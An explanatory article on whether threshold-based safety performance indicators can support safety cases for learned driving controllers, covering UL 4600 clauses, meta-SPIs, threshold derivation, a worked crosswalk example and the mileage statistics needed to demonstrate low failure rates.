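# Can a threshold-based safety performance indicator support a safety case for a learned controller in a road vehicle?

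## Safety cases, learned driving software and safety performance indicators

A safety performance indicator (SPI) is a measured quantity with a threshold, which engineers use to check one statement in the argument that a vehicle is safe. For example, a company that runs driverless taxis might use the indicator "unexpected emergency stops, at most one per 100,000 miles" to check the statement that its driving software seldom leaves a car with no option except to brake hard where it is. If the fleet drives two million miles in a month and makes 14 such stops, the rate is 0.7 per 100,000 miles and the statement stands. If it makes 26, the rate is 1.3, and the engineers have to find out why a statement they relied on was false.

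Most emergency stops hurt nobody, though Philip Koopman's *Automated Vehicle Safety Update for 2021* (2021) lists a false alarm that stopped a low-speed shuttle in Ohio in 2020 and injured a passenger. The main reason to count emergency stops is that a rising number suggests the software is meeting situations it cannot handle.

Aviation also uses the term "safety performance indicator", for measures of day-to-day operations. The idea came to self-driving vehicles with ANSI/UL 4600, an American safety standard for products that operate without human supervision. Its publisher, UL Standards & Engagement, says in *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) that the standard differs from a traditional UL standard because it uses a safety case.

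### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers usually draw it as a tree. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, describe the usual form: one claim at the root, sub-claims below it with an explicit reason why they add up to the claim above, and evidence at the tips. Koopman's 2021 slides contain a small example for a vehicle, which reads as follows once some illustrative evidence is filled in:

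1. Claim: the vehicle avoids pedestrians.
2. Argument: it detects them, then manoeuvres to avoid them.
3. Sub-claim: it detects pedestrians (evidence: detection tests).
4. Sub-claim: it manoeuvres around the pedestrians it has detected (evidence: simulation and track tests).
5. Sub-claim: it stops if it cannot manoeuvre (evidence: braking tests).

The emergency-stop indicator belongs beside line 5. Braking tests can show that the car is able to stop, but not how often it has to. A car that made an emergency stop every few miles would still pass them all. A failure this low in the tree may not lead to a crash, because other safeguards may catch it, whereas a failure at the root is itself a crash. Real safety cases are far longer than five lines, and according to Ratiu and colleagues, their size makes it feasible for engineers to attach indicators to only some of the claims.

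For a vehicle, the "stated environment" is its operational design domain (ODD): the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its makers intend it to drive. In an example from Koopman's 2020 blog posts on metrics, an ODD includes fair weather and rain but excludes snow and ice. Conditions on city streets do not stay within such limits. In *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?*, Koopman (2025) asks whether the usual definition of a safety case still works when the environment keeps changing, nobody can describe it in full, and no human driver is there to notice that the car has left it. His replacement definition omits the environment and requires a safety case to show that safety engineering has made the system meet a comprehensive set of constraints, which are limits that stakeholders impose on risk or other aspects of the system. A few months later, in *Quick Look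 At Redefining Safety* (2025), he repeated the older definition and also asked who or what handles a departure from the environment. Changing environments are also a problem for indicators, because a rate measured on dry suburban roads is poor evidence about a city centre in snow.

### What makes a number an SPI

In early 2021, UL 4600 defined SPIs as performance metrics specifically related to safety. Koopman thought this definition was too broad. That June, *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defined an SPI as a metric that is "supported by evidence" and is compared with a threshold to "condition a claim" in the safety case. Ratiu and colleagues quote the same definition from the standard itself.

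The metric is the number, here stops per 100,000 miles. It can also describe something other than driving, such as maintenance mistakes per thousand repairs or serious defects per thousand lines of code. "Supported by evidence" means that somebody has measured the metric, so a stop rate calculated from the design does not qualify until somebody counts stops. The threshold determines whether the measured value is acceptable. If one camera misses 1% of the objects it should detect, whether that is good enough depends on the car's other sensors and where the car drives. The claim is the statement that this comparison tests, and it has support while the measured value stays on the right side of the threshold. When the value crosses the threshold, which is called a threshold violation, Koopman and Kane regard the claim as falsified.

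A metric with no threshold, or with no safety claim that depends on it, is at most a key performance indicator (KPI), a figure companies use to track a product. For example, any taxi company will want to measure ride smoothness because passengers like a car that corners gently. Jerky control may or may not correlate with crashes, but smoothness remains a comfort metric until someone writes a safety claim that depends on it and sets a threshold.

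SPIs also differ from safety monitors, the on-board functions that track a vehicle's condition while it drives. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026) gives the example of the robotaxi company Zoox, whose "robot monitor" assesses overall vehicle health across hardware and software. A monitor assesses one car in real time, a scale at which many SPIs mean little. If a safety case allows one incident of some type per 100 million kilometres, a single incident may be within that rate or part of a bad trend, and only data from the whole fleet can show which.

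Engineers sort SPIs into lagging and leading indicators. A lagging indicator counts harm already done, such as injury crashes. A leading indicator counts events meant to predict harm, such as near misses or unexpected activations of a fallback. The emergency-stop indicator is a leading indicator. UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators on their own. Similarly, *In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting*, from the British transport research organisation TRL, advises regulators to combine the two kinds because a single measure drawn from traffic safety statistics is not sufficient.

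Leading indicators can give warning before anyone is hurt, but only if they predict harm. Koopman's *Safety Performance Indicator (SPI) metrics (Metrics Episode 14)* (2020) calls the link between many near misses and an eventual crash "a pretty good bet", which is plausible but still needs to be checked against crashes. Its stronger examples concern false assumptions that redundancy can hide. A car with two redundant computers can lose one of them every ten minutes without anyone on board noticing. If the safety case assumed one failure a year, the chance of losing both at once is far higher than the engineers calculated. Similarly, if the case assumes that a fallback works 99% of the time but it works only 90% of the time, the share of faults that get past it is ten times what the case allows.

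The line between leading and lagging indicators is not always clear in the literature. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) classes interventions by human drivers as lagging indicators, alongside accidents. But a takeover that prevents a crash harms nobody, so by the definition above it looks more like a leading indicator.

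### Software that learned to drive

A learned controller is driving software whose behaviour, or a safety-relevant part of it, comes from training on data rather than from written rules. How much of the behaviour is learned varies widely between vehicles.

In the narrowest case, only one component of an otherwise conventional system is learned. Herd and colleagues study a simulated example, a function that recognises motorway construction sites, in which a neural network finds traffic cones in camera images. In design-time tests the network found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a detection rate of 95.66%, which supports a claim in the safety case about the network's performance. The SPI applies once the car is driving. For each camera frame, a monitor computes the share of nearby cones that the network missed, and a share above the threshold counts as a violation. This is easy in simulation,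 where the position of every cone is known. On a real road, the misses have to be detected another way, for instance through a disagreement between one sensor and the others.

Older designs separate perception, prediction and planning, and engineers specify what passes between them. An end-to-end system instead maps sensor data to the vehicle's motion through networks that its developers train jointly. In the current Mercedes-Benz CLA, according to NVIDIA's *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Software Debuts in All-New Mercedes-Benz CLA*, an end-to-end stack does the core driving while a classical safety stack runs in parallel as a guardrail.

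Vision-language-action (VLA) models add language to learned driving software. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) presents a model that takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, writes a short chain of reasoning about the scene, and then produces a path for about the next six seconds. NVIDIA tested it in simulation and on urban roads. In March 2026 the Chinese carmaker XPENG said it would begin sending its second-generation VLA to customers' cars that month, Monika reported in Gasgoo's *XPENG to begin full-scale second-gen VLA push in late March* (2026). The term VLA is used loosely, though. CleanTechnica's *Volkswagen Becomes XPENG's First Customer for VLA 2.0 Intelligent Driving System* (2026) describes XPENG's system as going from vision to action without a language layer. VLA models that accept spoken or written instructions also introduce a new hazard. In *Safety Case Patterns for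 VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) give the example of a passenger who tells the car to reverse when somebody is standing behind it.

Engineers can attach an SPI to the cone detector because it has its own claim and an output they can compare with the truth. A pure end-to-end network may have no output that means "pedestrian detected", so an SPI for line 3 of the small safety case above would have nothing to measure unless the developers add one. In every design, engineers can still measure the car's behaviour and any conventional safeguards beside the network.

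### Four meanings of "nondeterministic"

People often call learned controllers nondeterministic, but they use the word in at least four senses. Strictly, it covers only run-to-run variation, meaning that the system can respond differently when the same situation is presented again.

A learned driving model can plan different paths from identical camera images. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines the code NVIDIA released for its driving model and identifies two sources of randomness. The model generates its reasoning one word fragment at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. It then starts from a random sequence of steering and acceleration values and refines it in ten steps. Paths that shared one piece of reasoning varied about as much as paths with separate reasoning, which suggests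 that the random starting values are enough to spread them. Generative planners like this one are becoming common in end-to-end driving, according to *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026). Developers can suppress much of the variation by using the same random numbers on every run.

**Input sensitivity.** A network may give the same output every time it sees the same image, yet a very different output for an image that looks the same to a person. In the experiments in *Off the Rails* (2026), deliberate and nearly invisible changes to the camera image made an end-to-end planner switch to an unsafe path. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that heavy image noise degraded six end-to-end models, and that a method for adapting them at run time recovered on average only 36.4% of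 the lost path accuracy and reversed only 30.0% of the rise in collision rate. A camera on a moving car almost never records the same image twice, so this sensitivity can look like randomness from outside even when the software is deterministic.

**Opacity.** Nobody can infer a trained network's behaviour from its design. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes traditional safety cases as depending on components whose behaviour engineers understand well, whereas developers discover what a modern AI system can do after they have trained it. The paper is about generative AI in general, but the point also holds for driving. A network with frozen weights and no random numbers is deterministic, but engineers still cannot infer its behaviour from its design.

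Retraining can replace one system with another, which is different from a single system varying from moment to moment. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) treats a thoroughly retrained component, or a move to another country, as a change that can shift the vehicle's failure rate. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) limits its statistical results to the period between one significant software update and the next.

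### Why fixed software still has a failure rate

A failure rate is the expected number of events of a stated kind per mile, hour or encounter. Software that always gives the same output for the same input can still have one, as *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) explains. The paper treats a program as a fixed mapping from its whole history of inputs to an output. Some histories lead to a correct output and a much smaller set leads to an incorrect one. Inputs arrive more or less at random, and occasionally one completes a history that leads to an incorrect output.

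The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. One of its faults showed up only when an operator typed a particular unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds, and operators needed practice before they could type that fast. The fault had been in the software from the start, but the overdoses appeared random to anyone watching the machine.

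Roads supply unusual inputs in the same way. Suppose a certain awkward junction layout turns up once every 10,000 miles. One controller is deterministic and fails in 1 of every 100 versions of that layout, always the same ones. Another draws random numbers and fails on 1% of its attempts, whatever the version. Written out, the contribution to the failure rate is

*rate = (encounters per mile) × (probability of failure per encounter)*

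and both controllers come to one failure per million miles. A counter on the fleet could not distinguish them. An engineer replaying the recorded failures could, because the deterministic controller would fail again every time and the other about once in a hundred tries.

Run-to-run variation is therefore not much of an obstacle to counting failures. Schäbe and Braband note that random numbers inside a program fit the same model as random influences from outside. For failures to arrive at a steady average rate, their model requires that faults are rare and independent of one another, and that neither the environment nor the software changes in a way that matters. Retraining breaks that last condition, and they say that even a bug fix usually turns a component into a different one for these purposes. Input sensitivity and opacity instead weaken the evidence that engineers would normally gather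 without driving. A pass on one test image is weaker evidence about the next, similar image, and engineers cannot make up the difference by inspecting the design. Zhao and colleagues conclude that machine learning rules out most of the established ways of gaining assurance, which makes records of actual operation matter more.

SPIs are one way to use such records, and they might help both before and after a vehicle's release. Before release, a company wants grounds for believing its safety claim. Koopman's 2020 post describes an SPI as something that provides evidence for the safety case, so months of test driving on the right side of a threshold should count as some evidence. Can they help establish the claim? After release, passengers already depend on the claim, and Koopman and Kane stress using SPIs to notice when it has stopped being true so that somebody can fix the problem. Can an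 indicator do that early enough to help keep the claim true when the software and the streets are both changing?

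## What crossing a threshold says about a claim

Crossing an SPI's threshold is stronger evidence against a claim than staying within it is for the claim. In the driverless-taxi example, a month with 26 emergency stops falsifies the statement that such stops are rare, at least as the engineers wrote it. After a month with only 14, the statement may still be false. If the software never notices a pedestrian, the car does not make the emergency stop it should, and the count does not rise. A controller that has become worse at noticing hazards could therefore make fewer stops, which would improve its indicator.

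In Ratiu and colleagues' logical account, an SPI captures only part of a claim's negation. A violated (false) SPI therefore makes the claim false, but the claim can also be false while its SPI is true.

Koopman and Kane regard a claim as falsified once its SPI is false, but an SPI can be violated even when the claim is true. If 8 of the 26 recorded stops were duplicates created by the logging software, the true rate would be 0.9 per 100,000 miles and the statement would stand. The threshold might also have been stricter than safety required, or the high rate that month might have been due to chance. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats a violation as the start of a root cause analysis, and the cause determines what changes.

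Their example is a fleet of automated trucks whose ODD excludes heavy snowfall. The safety case claims that the trucks recognise snowfall correctly, and the SPI is the rate at which they fail to. If the rate crosses its threshold, the engineers may find that they set the threshold wrongly and correct it. If they instead find that the trucks can drive into heavy snow without recognising it, they have to narrow the ODD or change the sensors, and rewrite that branch of the argument. Sometimes the fault lies in the template a company uses to build its arguments, and the company has to repair that as well.

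Loba and colleagues expect that early in commercial service, various violations will require only a new assumption or threshold. That is realistic, but it leaves a loophole, because changing the threshold is also the easiest way to end a violation. A company can defend the change only if it can explain where the old threshold came from.

### The argument behind a set of SPIs

Anyone who relies on SPIs to protect a safety case is also claiming that those SPIs will reveal a failing argument in time for somebody to act. UL 4600 and the literature around it often leave this reasoning implicit. Ratiu, Rohlinger, Stolte and Wagner, who worked at two Volkswagen companies and two German universities, wrote it out in the same tree form as a safety case.

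The root claim is that a company has built its SPIs into its safety management system (its standing procedures for handling risk) and uses them to keep the safety case valid throughout the vehicle's life. Three sub-claims support it: the company defines its SPIs systematically, collects and analyses violations, and responds to them.

To define SPIs systematically, the company first needs enough lagging SPIs to register every incident, loss and near miss at the level of the whole vehicle, leading SPIs that predict losses early enough for people to react, and SPIs on all the important branches of the safety case. It also has to revise the SPIs when the vehicle, the environment or the safety case changes.

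Data collection needs well-defined triggers, storage and transmission so that a violation on the road reaches the people who must deal with it. Analysts update the risk attached to a claim when its lagging SPI is violated, and estimate what losses might follow when a leading SPI is violated. They analyze the root cause of each violation and look for trends and correlations, including in data that belong to no SPI.

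The company can respond at three levels. It can revise the safety case and its SPIs. It can restrict operations, for instance by lowering speeds, closing off areas or, in an extreme case, grounding the fleet. It can also change the vehicle, including the software and its training data. How long it has to respond depends on how much the risk has risen and on the size of the fleet, since a larger fleet meets the same hazard more often.

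Having built the argument, Ratiu and colleagues attack it. They list 11 "challenge claims", each a way in which part of the argument could be false, and propose eight monitors called meta-SPIs, which are SPIs about the use of SPIs. Some meta-SPIs cover several challenges:

| How the argument could fail | What triggers the meta-SPI |
|---|---|
| No set of SPIs can detect enough of the ways the safety case may become invalid | A loss occurs, and no lower-level SPI was violated |
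| SPIs overlook too many false claims, predict too weakly or leave branches uncovered | An SPI on a high-level claim is violated, and none on the claims below it |
| Engineers get too little time to react | New violations of an SPI arrive before engineers finish analysing the old ones |
| Engineers cannot find causes quickly or precisely enough | The analysis of a violation ends without a conclusive cause |
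| Correlations and other data do not reveal changes or improve the SPIs | Violations continue, and the data offer no explanation |
| The response is too late or ineffective | The same SPI is violated again after the response |
| Revised SPIs predict no better than the old ones | High-level violations still come as a surprise |
| Restricting operations does not prevent losses | Violations continue under the restrictions |

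The meta-SPI in the top row tracks whether the company had any warning before each loss, which an ordinary lagging indicator such as a crash count does not show. If there was no warning, the SPIs failed too, and the company has to fix them as well as the car.

However, the monitor cannot act before a loss, so it is itself a lagging indicator. Ratiu and colleagues also give the meta-SPIs no numerical thresholds, so a single loss without warning could be one the company had already allowed for. The one-way inference also applies to the meta-SPIs. For example, if a car brushes past a pedestrian it never detected, and the company counts both high-level and low-level events from the car's own logs, neither count changes and no meta-SPI fires.

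Ratiu and colleagues call their work "only an initial step" and leave validation of the meta-SPIs to future work. In a follow-up on a related problem, *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, three of the four (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2025) study 171 AI-written challenges to two safety cases, one for adaptive cruise control and one for the protection system of CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Two human reviewers had rated each challenge for what was wrong, where and why. On the "why" part of the cruise-control challenges, they agreed in 42 of 75 cases (56%), no better than chance. This matters because the pattern relies on experts to recognise which challenges deserve a response, but it is not evidence about whether meta-SPIs work.

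In other follow-up work, Loba and colleagues, including Stolte, describe the maintenance process around violations. Herd and colleagues put numbers on individual claims and summarise the meta-SPIs but do not use them. None of these papers reports a trial of the meta-SPIs on a fleet, so for now the pattern is best read as a thorough set of questions for auditing a company's SPIs.

### What UL 4600 requires

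Ratiu and colleagues trace many of their sub-claims to clauses of UL 4600. Under each clause, the standard lists points that a safety case should address and grades them, from mandatory through required and highly recommended to recommended. By their account, the main provisions on SPIs are these:

- Clause 5.4.3 concerns the validity of evidence about behaviour that is difficult to reproduce. Here the standard requires SPIs.
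- Clause 6.5.1 concerns risk mitigation. The standard highly recommends using leading metrics to estimate the risk that remains, comparing those predictions with lagging results, and recalibrating the leading metrics continually.
- Under clause 9.1.4, a note says that companies must tie SPI data to the configuration item, such as a particular version of a component, from which they came.
- Clause 14.6.2 concerns software updates. When a company analyses the safety impact of an update, it has to consider whether the SPIs need updating too.
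- Section 16 deals entirely with metrics and SPIs. It requires them in the safety case and covers how to define them, collect violations, improve the product in response, and use other data to check and improve their predictive power. The rule against relying on lagging indicators alone is a note in this section.

Clause 5.4.3 fits learned controllers well. If a car can respond differently to the same crossing on two occasions, one successful test doesn't show how often it would succeed, and some of that evidence has to come from measurement on the road. Clause 9.1.4 is less conspicuous but just as important, because without it engineers could add up clean miles from five software releases and credit them all to the newest.

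Clause 6.5.1 highly recommends comparing leading indicators with lagging results but does not require it. That grading looks too weak, because a leading indicator is useful only if it predicts harm, and the comparison is how a company would find out that it does not. If a fleet's near-miss rate implies four injury crashes in ten million miles and the fleet has nine, someone has to revise the link between near misses and crashes. Otherwise, the near-miss threshold will continue to permit too much risk.

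Its scope statement, on the American National Standards Institute's web store, describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case. None of the clauses above supplies a threshold, so the company has to derive each one itself.

### Where a threshold can come from

Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, show how to derive thresholds from a risk model. Their example is an aircraft that taxis itself along a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position from optical sensors, and a conventional controller steers. The accident to avoid is running off the side of the runway.

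The model is a chain of events with barriers between them. Obscured runway markings can lead the aircraft to stray from the centreline, which can take it off the runway. One barrier disengages the neural network when the network is no longer reliable, and another is emergency braking. Each barrier has an "integrity", the probability that it works when needed. The model calculates the probability of the accident from the probabilities of the initial events and the integrities of the barriers.

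Denney and Pai attach indicators to events and barriers as well as to claims in the argument. They call the indicators, the measurements behind them and their links to the safety case a safety measurement basis. A threshold at the end of the chain of events comes straight from the safety target. If the target is at most one runway excursion per million taxi operations, that rate is the threshold.

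Thresholds for narrower conditions need more care. If 10% of operations happen at dusk on a wet runway, Denney and Pai suggest allowing one excursion per 100,000 operations of that kind. But a million operations would include 100,000 of these, so this would use up the whole allowance of one excursion per million and leave none for the other 900,000 operations.

For a barrier, the threshold comes from tests. In their invented figures, the barrier that disengages the network failed in 8 of 32 flight tests, so its estimated integrity is 75%. They add a safety margin of one standard deviation, which raises the required integrity to about 82.5%, and allow at most 2 failures in 10 operations, although 82.5% would strictly permit only one. Ten operations is also a very short window, because a barrier that works exactly 75% of the time would fail three or more times in almost half of such windows.

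Once operations begin, the operator lets the network stay engaged for longer before the barrier acts, to get aircraft off the runway faster. The barrier then fails four times in ten operations. Combining these results with the earlier tests lowers the barrier's estimated integrity from 75% to about 71%, and the four failures also raise the estimated frequency of obscured markings from 5% to 6.7%. The modelled probability of an excursion rises to 1.49 times its previous value, although the official risk category stays the same. When the operator relaxes emergency braking too, the probability rises to about 15 times the baseline and breaches the safety target. Denney and Pai call this gradual loosening practical drift. These changes could all happen without an aircraft leaving the runway, so a count of excursions would not reveal the increased risk.

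The derivation also makes it harder to change thresholds for convenience. An engineer who wants to allow more failures of one barrier has to show which other number in the model has improved. But the thresholds are only as good as the model. If two barriers can fail for the same reason, such as fog that blinds both sensors, treating them as independent will make the accident look far too unlikely. Denney and Pai acknowledge that their prototype passes only average values through the model, without their uncertainty, and that people may reasonably doubt such numbers for very rare events. On a road vehicle, the method suits the safeguards around a learned controller better than the controller itself, since an end-to-end network may contain nothing that corresponds to a single barrier.

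### One claim about pedestrians, worked through

Suppose a robotaxi company claims that its cars fail to yield to a pedestrian in at most 1 of every 10,000 encounters at crosswalks. Two sub-claims support this. The car detects the pedestrian in time for normal braking in all but 2 of every 1,000 encounters. When detection comes too late for that, emergency braking still lets the pedestrian go first 95% of the time. The arithmetic follows the chain:

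*0.002 late detections per encounter × 0.05 failures per late detection = 0.0001 failures per encounter*

The company attaches a late-detection SPI to the sub-claim about detection, with a limit of 2 late detections per 1,000 encounters. It attaches a yielding SPI to the main claim, with a limit of 1 failure to yield per 10,000 encounters.

Measurement limits what these SPIs can show. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* uses a similar crosswalk scenario and notes that nobody can directly measure the probability of a missed detection while the car is driving. It suggests proxies, such as uncertainty estimates from the perception network, or the time of day, weather and speed. Late detections are easier to find, because the recording shows when the car first detected the pedestrian. The recording has no such entry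 for a pedestrian the car never detected, so the late-detection SPI would still be met if every failure were a complete miss. The company therefore measures the yielding SPI separately, by having staff review video of the crossings.

In one month, the fleet has 200,000 encounters. The staff find 12 failures to yield, against an allowance of 20, and the yielding SPI is satisfied. The late-detection SPI allows 400 late detections and the logs contain 640, which is a violation. When the engineers divide the encounters by lighting, the cause becomes clearer:

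| Crosswalks | Encounters | Late detections | Late detections per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight or street lighting | 170,000 | 190 | 1.1 |
| Unlit, at night | 30,000 | 450 | 15 |
| All | 200,000 | 640 | 3.2 |

The sub-claim about detection is now false as written. The main claim is not, since its own SPI is 0.6 failures per 10,000 encounters, but one of the reasons the company gave for believing it no longer holds. The safety case is therefore incomplete even though the main claim's SPI looks good.

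If emergency braking succeeds 95% of the time, 640 late detections should have led to about 32 failures to yield, but the staff found only 12. Emergency braking may work better than the company assumed, about 98% of the time, or the reviewers may have missed some failures. The company would prefer the first explanation, because a 98% success rate would justify a higher threshold of roughly 5 late detections per 1,000, and the overall rate would no longer violate it. But the company cannot rely on that explanation until it has checked the reviewers' work, for instance by having a second team watch a sample of the same videos. Either way, the rate at unlit crosswalks is 15 per 1,000, which exceeds even the higher threshold.

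So the argument itself has to change. The company removes unlit crosswalks at night from the ODD and adds a claim, with evidence, that the cars can recognise and avoid streets that have them. It splits the detection sub-claim in two, one for lit and one for unlit crosswalks, each with its own SPI. The unlit sub-claim stays unsupported until a retrained network passes new tests. Data from the retrained network go into a separate record, because the 200,000 earlier encounters came from different software.

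The company should decide in advance how fast this happens. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends specifying, for each monitored condition, the assumption behind it, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and the authority responsible for resolving the event. In this case, the company might already have required the head of operations to withdraw the cars from the affected streets within 24 hours, even if the cause was still unknown.

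### Only an alarm?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still deny that SPIs are evidence for safety. On this view, an SPI is like a smoke alarm. When it sounds, something is wrong, but its silence is no substitute for an electrician checking the wiring. Likewise, the case for the car comes from design, analysis and tests, and SPIs only warn that this case has failed.

Much of the literature treats a crossed threshold as evidence against a claim, but does not treat staying within the threshold as evidence for it. Ratiu and colleagues describe SPIs as a means of collecting counter-evidence, and they draw conclusions about a claim only from violations. Herd and colleagues point out that in an ordinary safety case, where claims are simply accepted or rejected, an SPI can refute a claim or leave it unchanged, but cannot show that it has become somewhat better supported. According to *CUBICS*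 (2026), runtime monitors typically report only whether a constraint was violated, without any confidence in a probability of failure. Companies also choose their own thresholds, so a company can set one it expects to meet and learn nothing from meeting it.

But Koopman and Kane write that a true SPI supports its claim, and there is a good reason to agree. If a false claim would probably have produced a violation by now, and no violation has appeared, the claim is more credible than before. Probability theory gives the size of the effect:

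*odds after = odds before × P(no violation if the claim is true) ÷ P(no violation if the claim is false)*

Suppose engineers are 80% confident in a claim before seeing any driving data, which is odds of 4 to 1. If the claim is true, the SPI still has a 5% chance of a violation through bad luck. If the claim is false, the chance is 90%. A record with no violations then multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.10, or 9.5, and confidence rises to 97%. If the chance of a violation under a false claim were only 10%, the same record would multiply the odds by about 1.06, and confidence would rise from 80% to 81%.

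The sceptic is therefore right about many SPIs, but not all. How much a clean record supports a claim depends on how likely it was that a false claim would have been caught. Even the smoke alarm gives some evidence about the wiring if it works, hangs near the fuse box, and has been there for ten years. When a company cites an SPI in its favour, somebody should be able to say what would have happened to the measurement if the claim had been false.

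Some newer methods also count good monitoring results as support for a claim. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) links monitors to individual claims so that their output can reinforce, weaken or reopen a claim. Herd and colleagues calculate the change in confidence for their cone detector. They group camera frames in tens and count a frame as a violation if the network missed at least half of the nearby cones. For each group, they calculate degrees of belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Ten frames without violations give 0.83 belief and 0.17 uncertainty, while seven frames without violations and three with them give 0.58 belief, 0.25 disbelief and the same uncertainty. The method then merges the result with the confidence from design-time tests.

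The rule for updating confidence is deliberately different from the standard probability calculation, which would lower the detection rate only from 95.66% to 95.55% after adding seven successes and three failures to the design-time totals. So that a violation in a safety-critical system counts at once, the rule also moves some belief directly into disbelief. Confidence drops sharply after a violation and recovers slowly as frames without violations accumulate. This is a reasonable policy for deciding when to intervene, but the resulting number is no longer a probability that the claim is true.

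The part of the rule that raises confidence is more doubtful, because of the 50% threshold. Suppose the network deteriorates until it misses 15% of cones, over three times the rate in the design-time tests. If ten cones are in view and the misses are independent, about 99% of frames still pass. Roughly nine in ten groups of ten frames then contain no violation, and each of those groups raises confidence in a claim that has become false. Successive frames also show nearly the same scene, so ten clean frames may provide little more evidence than one. Herd and colleagues assume that groups of frames are independent and plan to relax this assumption.

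A stricter threshold would help the cone detector, which encounters thousands of cones, but it would do little for claims about very rare failures. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for system-safety engineers, describes an analysis of commercial aviation, where the claimed accident rate was at most one in a billion hours. The limited operation before certification "added almost nothing" to the confidence engineers already had. An aircraft type a hundred times more dangerous than claimed would have had only about one chance in a thousand of an accident in its first 10,000 hours.

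## How much driving a failure-rate threshold needs

Fatal car crashes, like airliner accidents, are so rare that a fleet must drive a long way without one before its record is evidence of a low fatality rate. A short calculation gives the distance.

Suppose a car has a probability *p* of failing in any one mile, where "failing" means whatever event the threshold limits. The probability that it gets through the mile is 1 − *p*. The probability that it gets through *n* miles is that number multiplied by itself *n* times, and when *p* is very small the result is close to an exponential:

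*P(no failure in n miles) = (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)*

Now suppose a fleet has driven *n* miles without a failure, and its engineers want to rule out a failure rate of *p* or more. If the rate really were *p*, the clean record would be a piece of luck with probability e^(−pn). Engineers who tolerate a 5% chance of such luck set this expression equal to 0.05. That makes *pn* equal to the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3:

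*n ≈ 3 / p*

The rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 3/*n* failures per mile after *n* miles without a failure. This bound is the highest failure rate that the record does not rule out. The 95% means that a fleet with a higher rate would drive *n* miles without a failure less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the rate is below the bound, which also depends on how plausible that claim was before any driving.

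Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this to human driving in the United States in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes for every 100 million miles driven. To show that it is no worse than human drivers, a fleet needs 275 million miles without a death, 3.9 million without an injury or 1.6 million without a crash. Many injuries and crashes go unreported. With Kalra and Paddock's higher estimates of the true rates, 103 injuries and 382 crashes per 100 million miles, the distances fall to about 2.9 million and 0.8 million miles.

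*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the upper bound after 7.14 million miles without a death as roughly 0.42 deaths per 100 million miles, well below the human rate. That figure is too low by a factor of 100. The correct bound is three divided by 7.14 million, or 42 deaths per 100 million miles, which is nearly 40 times the human rate.

The car industry has a similar calculation in ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise even when nothing in the vehicle has broken. One of its annexes works through an automatic emergency braking system that might brake for no reason. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that the accepted rate of such braking comes from traffic statistics. The system must not brake without cause more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. The annex then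 converts that rate into a required driving distance.

An SPI compares its threshold with the measured rate, which may meet the threshold long before the upper confidence bound does. After 50 million miles without a death, a fleet's measured rate is zero, but by the rule of three its 95% bound is 6 deaths per 100 million miles, over five times the human rate. The gap is smaller when there are events to count, but it remains. The driverless taxis' rate of 0.7 emergency stops per 100,000 miles met the threshold of 1, but the 95% bound was about 1.09, so that month's data did not demonstrate the claim. A second identical month would lower the bound to 0.96.

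### Why showing an improvement takes billions of miles

A record with no failures is the easiest to analyse, but real fleets have failures. Kalra and Paddock therefore also asked how far a fleet must drive to estimate its failure rate to within 20%, and how far it must drive to show that it is 20% better than human drivers.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Clean miles to show the fleet is no worse | Miles to estimate the rate within 20% | Miles to show a 20% improvement |
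|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 8.8 billion | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 125 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 51 million | 65 million |

The precision of a failure-rate estimate depends on the number of events observed. Estimating a rate to within 20% with 95% confidence requires about 96 events. At the fatality rate of human drivers, 96 deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles.

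The requirement in the last column is the hardest to meet. Kalra and Paddock first calculate that showing a fleet causes 20% fewer deaths than human drivers takes about 5 billion miles, the figure people usually quote. Over that distance human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the safer fleet about 43 on average. Chance typically moves a count of 43 up or down by six or seven, so a gap of 11 is barely enough to be convincing. The safer fleet would still fail the test half the time. Raising its chance of passing to 80% takes 11 billion miles, over which human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the fleet about 99. A fleet only 5% safer would need 215 billion miles for the same chance of passing.

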